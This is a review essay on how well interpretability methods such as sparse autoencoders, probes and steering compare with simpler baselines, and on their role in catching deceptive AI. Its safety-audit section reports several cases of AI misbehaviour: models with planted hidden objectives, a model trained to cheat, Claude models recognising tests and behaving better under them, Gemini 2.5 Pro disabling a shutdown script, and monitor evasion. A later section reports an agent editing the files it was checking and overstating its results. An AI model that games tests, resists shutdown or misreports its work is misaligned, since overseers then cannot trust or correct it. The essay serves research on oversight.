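|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Slightly worse with autoencoder probes available |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Imbalanced data | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | Autoencoder probe no better than logistic regression on average |
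| Shifted data | Test prompts translated or otherwise altered | Autoencoder probes often worse than logistic regression |

In the standard condition, the engineer would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, which would have slightly worsened the overall results. Validation scores predict test scores poorly when labels are wrong or data has shifted, so for those conditions the team compared a single autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe.

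In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". One autoencoder feature did this with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French. The feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one, though an engineer reading its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to respond to both.

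Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why an earlier team at Anthropic reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. That team's probes could use information from every word of a prompt, while most probes use only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave autoencoder probes this ability, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the baseline a good way to combine information across words, the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say this happened repeatedly, with promising results vanishing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

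The autoencoders did better at exposing errors in the data. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but it often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. Logistic regression could also pick out mislabelled sentences. It was about as accurate as the single feature overall, but considerably less accurate on the sentences where the vote and the original labels disagreed.

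The two studies share some researchers and rely mainly on the same published set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, so they are not fully independent. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on a Llama model. They also compared eight autoencoder designs and found that the newer ones were at most slightly better, by a margin that was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that probing performance is only a proxy for usefulness. The results could also be due to poor autoencoders rather than a flaw in the idea behind them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data.

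### Steering and concept detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts, taken from published labels of autoencoder features, at each of four places across two Gemma models. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept.

One of the simplest methods they tested is the difference in means. It averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that do not, and uses the result as a direction:

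v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

A researcher detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along v, and steers with the same vector. In the prompting baseline, the researcher asks a language model whether the concept is present, or tells the model to include it.

For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce a simple average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. For example, if the concept is baseball, a response that mentions it in every sentence but ignores the user's instruction scores 0.

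| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
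| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The detection results depend as much on the features' labels as on the autoencoders. When AxBench picked the feature that best fitted the training examples, instead of the one whose published label named the concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoders evidently had many features that could detect the concepts but were labelled as something else. However, a classifier that counts words scores about as well, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

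The methods also ranked differently on detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. Prompting steered better than every method that acts on activations, but the difference in means, which reads activations, was slightly better than prompting at detection. *AxBench* is therefore evidence against steering with internal methods as they stood in early 2025 and against autoencoders for both tasks, but not against reading concepts from activations.

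In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. They labelled features with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. It was still not fully competitive with prompting.

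This is good evidence that bad labels explain much of the poor steering score. However, Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features their procedure had selected as promising, whereas an engineer usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. Their LoRA score also comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products. They call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model, and see its value in checking whether a label describes what a feature does.

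The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares internal methods with one another. One half tests how well methods find the components and connections behind a behaviour. Methods that estimate each connection's effect or learn which connections to keep did best. The other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the carried digit in a sum. In this half, distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on labelled examples, did best, and autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw neurons.

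### Failures of a web agent

Most of these tasks involve a single prompt, but *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that operates live websites over many steps. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 cases, it invented an action that wasn't on the list, often by trying to type into a search box that didn't exist.

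A linear probe predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering along a direction from a probe at a slightly later position corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into errors. At those rates, steering would reduce the errors in 1,000 actions from 326 to about 96, of which 49 would be uncorrected and 47 new.

The other methods achieved much less. The best adjustment of particular attention heads and layers fixed 8.9% of errors. A pretrained autoencoder yielded no clearly interpretable features for the problem, perhaps because it was trained on ordinary text rather than on agents at work. But when Aghzal and colleagues changed the text format of the action list without changing the actions, the probe's predictions got much worse and steering lost much of its effect.

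The study's aim was to explain the errors, and its main results do not include a comparison with a simple fix. Since an invented action is by definition missing from the list, a few lines of ordinary code can catch every one after the model writes it and prompt the model to choose again. The probe would be worth using if it saved time by acting earlier, and steering would be if it led to better choices than a second attempt. Neither method has yet explained why the model invents actions. Such an explanation might help developers prevent errors that no list can catch.

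### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend autoencoders in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In nearly all the comparisons where autoencoders failed to beat simpler methods, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Linear probes are designed for that situation, whereas autoencoders are naturally suited to finding concepts that researchers had not thought to look for.

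The distinction fits much of the evidence. Autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on harmful intent, front-page headlines and the *AxBench* concepts, all of which were known in advance. Smith and colleagues used an autoencoder to find the question marks in Alpaca, which they had not expected. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data.

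But discovery, like detection, needs to be tested against a simpler baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder feature to find an unexpected flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments from other texts and found that it was also most active on punctuation. The simpler method could therefore also have exposed the flaw, but the pattern was easier to recognise because they already knew what to look for.

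A fair test would hide the answer from the teams being compared. The organisers could plant several unusual properties in a dataset or a model and give each team the same time and computing budget. One team would use autoencoders, and the others would use probes, clustering, keyword search or a language model that reads samples and suggests patterns. The organisers would count how many planted properties each team found and how many of its other suggestions failed on new data. They would also have to count autoencoder training against that team's budget, because training takes substantial resources unless someone has already published a suitable autoencoder.

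Some evidence of this kind exists for datasets. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on numerical representations of texts and used the features to suggest what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines attract clicks. On real data, they reported about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods produced, with far less computation than methods that rely on language models throughout. This is an improvement over baselines, but it comes from researchers who also proposed the distinction, and it concerns patterns in texts rather than the mechanisms of the model that processes them. The evidence is less clear for finding hidden problems in a model. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise where his own team used autoencoders.

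Marks also points to a case between the two categories, in which researchers know which concept they are worried about but have no data that separates it from the one they want. Suppose every favourable film review in a training set is long and every unfavourable one is short. A probe trained on this set cannot distinguish praise from length, and more examples of the same kind won't help. Someone with labelled features could remove the ones that respond to length and keep the ones that respond to praise.

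Marks and his colleagues used a similar approach to remove much of a biography classifier's reliance on gender, without using gender labels. Other researchers later got good results by deleting gendered words from the text, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed. He still expects internal methods to have an advantage on problems that can't be solved with a list of words, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. One participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, because developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

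## Evidence from safety audits and the dispute over detecting deception

Many supporters of interpretability see catching deceptive AI as its main purpose. A deceptive model behaves well while developers are watching but pursues a different aim when it has the chance. It could pass external tests on purpose, so supporters hope to find evidence of its real aim inside the network. Critics doubt that researchers can do this, and some think other work would do more for safety.

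### Segerie's case against most routes to impact

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might help and rejected most of them. His general objection is that other methods can probably achieve whatever people hope to achieve with interpretability, and do it better.

The list included predicting what future models will be able to do. Nanda's example was the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Models acquire these heads abruptly during training, which suggests that new abilities can also arrive abruptly. Segerie replied that researchers could see the jump without looking inside the model, by measuring how well it copied random sequences. Looking inside helped explain the jump but hadn't predicted it.

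Segerie also discussed auditing models for deception. He cited safety researcher Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer some means of combating deception, and put the field at level two. He quoted Hubinger's warning that a deceptive model may have no deceptive plan to find. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have planned for one, just as a factory-cleaning robot needs no plan for waking up in a jungle.

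Segerie was most confident in rejecting "enumerative safety", the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous or may only be good at recognising guns. Dangerous abilities such as hacking also combine many ordinary features, and removing those would make the model less useful.

Segerie also feared that partial understanding would create false confidence, and that companies would use safety research to make risky development look responsible. He objected to the field's priorities as well. At one training programme for safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. He wanted more people to work on governance, on tests for dangerous capabilities and on keeping models' reasoning in plain English so that people can monitor it. He did not want interpretability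 research to stop.

He also worried that the research would help developers build more capable models, and said that knowledge of induction heads had already led to better network designs. Potts cites the same episode as a success because it shows that interpretability leads to practical improvements. The two disagree about whether faster progress in AI is welcome.

### Replies and a partial retraction

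Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied that nobody can list the uses of a discovery in advance, just as people could not have described the applications of electricity before they knew what it was. He considers interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning and thinks this alone justifies it. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were choosing it. Segerie answered that one could defend almost any research with the same argument. Ngo then offered a narrower test, which was to look for deep problems with striking phenomena and rapid feedback from experiments.

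That test may identify good science, but good science doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Another participant in the discussion compared the problem to mass-producing superconductors. A theory of how superconductors work would be valuable, but designing a superconductor that a factory can make cheaply is a separate problem, and engineers sometimes make progress on it without the theory.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended his team's work as a bet on giving researchers new abilities that they could use to build or improve safety techniques. He also thought that Segerie's preferences made most sense for someone who wanted a very long pause in AI development, in which case those preferences counted against most technical safety work. Segerie confirmed that coordination and a safety culture were his main goals. Part of his case is therefore about how to divide a small number of researchers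 between causes, which results about probes or circuits cannot settle.

Hubinger complained that Segerie had quoted only half of his view. He thinks detecting deception with interpretability is extremely hard, but he expects the alternatives to be harder. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, fails if the deception doesn't appear there in readable form.

Segerie later went back over his post and graded his own claims:

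| Claim in 2023 | His later assessment |
|---|---|
| Other methods do better at whatever interpretability is for | Basically right so far, but perhaps not in future |
| Interpretability does not predict future systems | Right |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | A little too strong, though auditing without interpretability is much simpler |
| Listing a model's features cannot make it safe | Possibly wrong |
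| Controlling a model through its activations adds little to prompting | Overconfident |
| Interpretability may do harm by making AI more capable | Probably wrong |
| Useful results will be too dangerous to publish | Wrong |

Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. He was also surprised by how well simple probes detected models with a planted backdoor, although he wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task outside interpretability. These concessions mostly remove his claims about harm and impossibility and leave a claim about comparative usefulness, which experiments can test.

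### One layer among several

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He argued against that belief in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), written partly in response to an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. He predicts that no current line of research, internal or external, will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system. The usual argument for interpretability is that a model can fake its answers more easily than its thoughts. Nanda considers this a double standard, because people who make the argument take the flaws of external tests seriously but overlook equally serious flaws in internal ones.

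One of those flaws is the difficulty of proving that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one would tell researchers something important, but if they find none, they may have missed it. One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid this problem by running only the part they understood. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50% of even the small parts of a model that it addresses. Nanda added that pieces that make sense individually might still combine into something unexpected. Experiments have also shown that models can sometimes evade monitors that read their activations.

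Nanda concludes that developers should combine many imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. An internal monitor can be useful even if it is no better than an external one, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a language model that reads another model's written reasoning misses 10 of every 100 dangerous actions, and a probe on the activations misses 30. If their mistakes are independent, only 3 actions get past both, so an alarm triggered by either one catches 97. But if the probe misses every action that the language model misses, adding it can produce more false alarms and the total caught stays at 90.

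How the two checks are combined also matters. Because probes take little compute, Nanda suggests using them as a first layer that triggers a more compute-intensive check when they detect something. With the same invented numbers and independent mistakes, the reader would then see only the 70 actions the probe flagged and would catch 63 of them. An engineer who wants to save compute this way has to make the probe more sensitive and accept more false alarms. If the probe missed only 5, the two layers would catch about 86.

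Nanda would probably start by monitoring the written reasoning of the first very powerful systems, not by using interpretability. A commenter who works on controlling untrusted AI doubted that such monitoring would be available when it mattered most, since future models may reason in a form that people cannot read. If so, methods that examine a model's internals would become more valuable, but researchers would lose an important source of evidence for checking them.

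### Audits of models with planted flaws

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find an objective planted in a model. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to do what it had been taught reward models favoured, including things that its training had never rewarded.

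Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

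The result shows that a team with enough access can find a hidden objective, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability than it may seem. The successful teams had access to both the training data and the model's internals, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The data also contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence. Only four teams took part, and the researchers who reported the result had also built the model.

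External methods, such as supplying the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue, did better in other tests on the same model. A commenter on Nanda's post warned that such methods may look powerful only because researchers had not trained the test models' outputs very heavily. Companies train their products much harder to sound friendly and harmless, so a real chatbot's answers may reveal less than a test model's, while its internals remain informative. This is a plausible reason to distrust the external results, but to test it, researchers would need to increase that training and check which methods stop working.

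*AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark that Marks helped to build, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with external ones, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well in isolated tests did not help the agent, so finding a relevant feature and drawing the right conclusion from it are separate steps.

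OpenAI researchers reported a case where an internal measurement picked up a difference that a behavioural test missed. They trained a version of GPT-4o to cheat on its tasks. Both the original and the cheating version scored 0% on their main test of misaligned behaviour, but an autoencoder feature that they had linked to a toxic persona was noticeably more active in the cheating version. The researchers knew which model had the flaw and could compare it with a clean copy, whereas an auditor with only one suspicious model would have to decide what level of activity was abnormal.

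### Internal analysis before release

Anthropic has analysed the internals of models before releasing them. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. But the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, so this score could not show how it would behave outside them. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they steered the model against this difference during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

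Steering therefore revealed a problem with the tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better at this. The model's rate in ordinary use may differ from 8%. It could be higher, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests. It could also be lower, because steering can disturb a model in other ways and may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Anthropic reported these results itself and has not published the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment.

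In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which train one language model to describe another's activations in words. They report that during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They also report that investigating agents with this tool outperformed baselines on a model with planted flaws, even without access to the model's training data, which would address one weakness of the 2025 auditing game. But they warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the describing model may add things the activation doesn't contain. An auditor would need to confirm a description by other means before acting on it.

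Potts offers a counter-example from OpenAI. In 2025, GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or other mechanistic finding helped anyone foresee the problem or fix it. If interpretability had played a meaningful role, Potts, who is sympathetic to the field, would have counted this as the safety success story it lacks.

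This supports Segerie's claim that simpler methods often suffice, but it provides little evidence about detecting deception because GPT-4o did not hide its flattery. Potts makes a similar distinction. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing from the outside in the near term. He would still invest seriously in interpretability because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

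### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly trying to improve reconstruction scores, and more once it asked what it could do with the method, as in the tests it reported in March 2025.

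The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as preventing future models from recognising tests. It then chooses a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models and that should track this goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. The team still allows curiosity-driven work, but researchers aim to check after about two weeks whether it has produced something that helps with an objective task.

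In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers explained this behaviour without examining the model's activations. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

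Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the old aim. Gao, who works at OpenAI, rejects claims that the ambitious programme is dead and points to progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. Some of that progress comes from training models with very few connections. He argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing, even if less ambitious methods deliver value sooner. One commenter asked what a full understanding would enable besides debugging. Another objected to pursuing something probably impossible just because it would be good to have.

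Ngo objected to the pragmatic strategy for the same reason he had objected to Segerie. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and thinks that demanding such an explanation steers people away from important discoveries. A reply defended incremental work, saying that it produces the vast majority of progress. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes too many already do.

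A different objection, made by a critic in 2026, is that the pragmatic strategy has the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but they have to compete on scores with people who don't. Projects that explain something without raising a score don't survive. The critic cites natural language autoencoders as an example, because their descriptions may be useful although nobody can trace them to a mechanism.

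This is a real danger for tasks such as steering Sonnet 4.5, where researchers can get a better result without learning how the model recognises a test. But the DeepMind team also accepts proxy tasks in which researchers use an explanation to make a surprising prediction and then check it. Finding a planted objective tests understanding too, because the investigators have to say what the model is trying to do. The objection is therefore strongest against projects that measure only a change in behaviour. The critic's prediction that such projects will crowd out the others is a claim about researchers' incentives, supported by one example.

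## How papers report their claims, and the criteria for a rigorous one

Readers can judge a finding only if its authors state what they claim, what they assume and how to repeat the work. Two reviews from 2026 checked whether interpretability researchers do this, one by reading the papers and the other by running the code.

### Unstated assumptions behind causal claims

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. Eight of the abstracts implied a causal claim and two made one outright. Six papers discussed some of the assumptions behind their claims, but none had a section that listed them.

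Economists expect a paper to list the assumptions behind its claims. Suppose people who took a training course later earn more than people who didn't. The gap measures the effect of the course only if the two groups would have earned the same without it. Economists call this an identification assumption, because the data identify the effect only if it holds.

Lin and Liu summarise their complaint as "validation is not identification". A validation metric records what happened when researchers intervened, whereas an identification assumption is what allows them to conclude that their proposed mechanism was the reason. For example, patching a direction in the film-review model may reverse its verdicts. This shows that the model normally uses the direction only if the patch did not activate a route that usually lies idle, as Makelov and colleagues suspected of one direction in GPT-2 small. The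 number of reversed verdicts cannot settle that. Lin and Liu identify similar gaps for other methods:

| Method | What researchers usually measure | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | The effect passes through the proposed components and no parallel route |
| Steering with an autoencoder feature | Change in behaviour | The feature is a basic unit of the model |
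| Causal abstraction | Share of interventions with the predicted outcome | The search found a real match and did not create one |
| Probing followed by ablation | Fall in performance | The concept sits in one place and the ablation removed all of it |

The audit has serious limits, most of which Lin and Liu acknowledge. They chose the ten papers by hand, and a single coder rated them. Two coders then rated 30 papers using only the abstracts and details such as the title and venue. They recorded no assumptions section in any of the 30, but they couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text had one. The finding that such sections are missing therefore depends on the ten papers whose text the first coder searched.

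The two coders also disagreed often. They gave the same rating for disclosure of assumptions to 57% of papers, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26. Lin and Liu count either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as offering a validation metric in place of an assumption, depending on how they settle the disagreements.

At least one of the ratings seems too harsh. Lin and Liu found no attempt at falsification in Wang and colleagues' paper on the IOI circuit, and write that the paper never addresses the possibility of parallel routes. But Wang and colleagues did check for such routes with their completeness test, and they reported the cases where their circuit did badly on it. They didn't list their assumptions, but a careful reader could learn that one of them was doubtful.

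Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and number their assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, they would provide a test, analyze what happens if it is false, or describe the result that would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed. Papers that make no causal claim would be exempt.

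### Running the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns interpretability projects and checks the results against the written report. They tested it on 30 projects. Only ten were research projects written by people, all with public code. An AI research agent produced the other 20, ten of which tried to replicate known findings and ten of which investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

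Over 90% of the projects failed on reproducibility, and 80% failed on coherence, which includes whether the conclusions match the results. These figures combine human and AI work, so they are not failure rates for published research.

A project also failed if it missed a single pass-or-fail check in any of the agent's three runs through the list. Reproducibility has at least ten checks, including one for needlessly repeated code. If a project had an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten checks, it would pass them all only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The headline rate is therefore a poor measure of how many findings are wrong.

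Human-written projects passed 78.9% of the individual checks, AI replications 75.0% and AI work on open questions 75.7%. The groups differed most on whether they reported a measure of uncertainty, such as error bars or significance tests. Six of the ten human-written projects did, and none of the 20 AI projects did. But only human-written projects failed the checks on whether a finding or method carries over to another model, input or task. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to their choice of AI tasks, and passing required only one successful example.

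One human-written project on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in the paper, and another included a notebook file that would not open. The AI research agent made a worse error when it tried to replicate the IOI circuit. It wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name on average.

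A project can also fail a check when the full data support its finding more strongly. In a replication on acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 but did not mention that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, and the project failed because the two numbers differed by more than 5%.

Three of the study's authors repeated the evaluation by hand, with one person per project. They agreed with the evaluating agent on over 80% of checks. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures they found, plus 51 they had missed. But it tended to count ambiguous checks as passes, and in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to test. The agent is more useful for finding specific faults that a person can confirm than for estimating how common such faults are.

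### Complaints from 2023

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) traces one older complaint to Stephen Casper, who argued in 2023 that the field needed the rigour of engineering. He objected to papers that show results only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples. In early work on image classifiers, for instance, researchers displayed synthetic images that were easy to describe, while the images for a typical neuron were much harder to interpret. If researchers search thousands of neurons and show only the clearest few, readers can't tell how often the method works.

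Toy tasks drew criticism at the same time. Researchers had explained in detail how small networks do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. But people can program such tasks themselves, so they can easily guess what algorithm the network might use. Engineers mostly need neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, and guessing the algorithm is much harder there. Researchers also seldom explained why they had chosen a task, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had tried others and failed.

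Another complaint was that the field was isolated. Generating explanations took a lot of expert labour, and existing work on writing programs automatically might have helped, but researchers had paid little attention to it.

Researchers can now propose circuits automatically, test their methods on networks with known circuits and compare sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on more than a hundred datasets. Some have looked for hidden objectives in chatbots. The new proposals for standards draw on econometrics, statistics and the philosophy of science, so the field is also less isolated. But toy tasks remain common. The known findings that Bai and colleagues used for replication cover modular arithmetic, checking that brackets balance and picking the largest number from a list. Lan and colleagues still list hand-picked examples and missing sanity checks as pitfalls.

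### Proposed standards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which repeated the dead-salmon demonstration on a random network, divides the field's problems into four failure modes. The examples and most of the remedies below refer to the film-review model.

| Failure mode | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings | A second sample of reviews yields a different circuit | Repeat the search, report the variation and correct for multiple tests |
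| Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits well | Sentiment is not a single direction, so every linear probe does badly | Report the remaining error and consider other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits reproduce the verdicts | Add interventions that separate them, or report both |
| Mismatch: the measurement isn't about the claim | A probe reads sentiment, and the authors conclude that the model computes it | Narrow the claim or measure what it is about |

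The paper scores an explanation by its average error over a set of questions about the network. If q is a question and D measures the gap between two answers, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Suppose the network where components A and B both carry the verdict is tested with three questions: what it outputs without intervention, with A set to 1, and with B set to 1. An explanation that mentions only A gives the wrong answer when B is set to 1 on an unfavourable review. If the questions are equally likely and half the reviews are unfavourable, its error is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the authors ask only the first question, its error is 0, so readers need to know which questions the authors asked.

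Under the paper's reporting steps, authors would specify the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions they are asking, the kinds of explanation they considered and the measure of error. They would then report how much error remains, whether other explanations fit equally well, how much the result varies, how it compares with suitable controls and what type of claim it supports. This need not take much work. A comparison with 20 randomised networks can produce a p-value as low as 1/21, or just under 0.05.

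Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them means that researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs and on altered inputs. It should also be predictive, letting researchers work out what the model will do in conditions they haven't tried.

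They illustrate the difference with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to give the doctor a gender. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active on all such sentences might represent either "doctor" or "male". Both interpretations hold up on similar data, but they lead to different predictions about a female doctor, and only the first suggests that the model infers gender from profession.

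Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. They judge probes reproducible, and possibly falsifiable and predictive, but say sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. These ratings are judgements based on earlier studies, not a new experiment, and they depend on what "reproducible" means. Bai and colleagues ask whether someone can rerun a project and get the same numbers, which is possible even if the finding fails on other inputs.

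Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a more demanding standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation should be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe how one step causes the next and be open to refutation. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. For explanatory faithfulness, the activations sᵢ that the explanation predicts at each layer i should be close to the model's actual activations xᵢ. A list of insults might flag the same hostile reviews as the film-review model without matching any of its steps.

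This is a better test of a mechanism than matching outputs, but it is hard to apply when the explanation uses concepts. Researchers then need a map from the concepts to the activations, which raises the problem Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps.

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop its standards through continuous public review. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. To catch such problems sooner, Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers would post replications, negative results and objections, and draw on these to debate guidelines. Software would track the assumptions behind each claim and alert people following the claim if an assumption turned out to be false.

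Biologists have done something similar by agreeing on the minimum information to report about certain gene experiments. But Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users for their site, and they concede that researchers currently gain little from checking other people's work.

### Where the proposals conflict

The proposals differ on whether an explanation has to be useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as tools for prediction and control, but warns that a usefulness score can mislead without a control or a measure of uncertainty. Lan and colleagues reject the view that practical success is enough. Anyone who claims that a method steers a model well still has to define "well" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge an explanation by how well it matches the model's mechanism, whether or not it is useful.

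The conflict mostly disappears if authors have to demonstrate usefulness only when they claim it. A correct account of how the film-review model combines two adjectives can be good science without helping any engineer, and a monitor that catches more wrong verdicts than simpler methods is useful even if nobody knows why it works. It is a mistake to offer either correctness or usefulness as evidence of the other.

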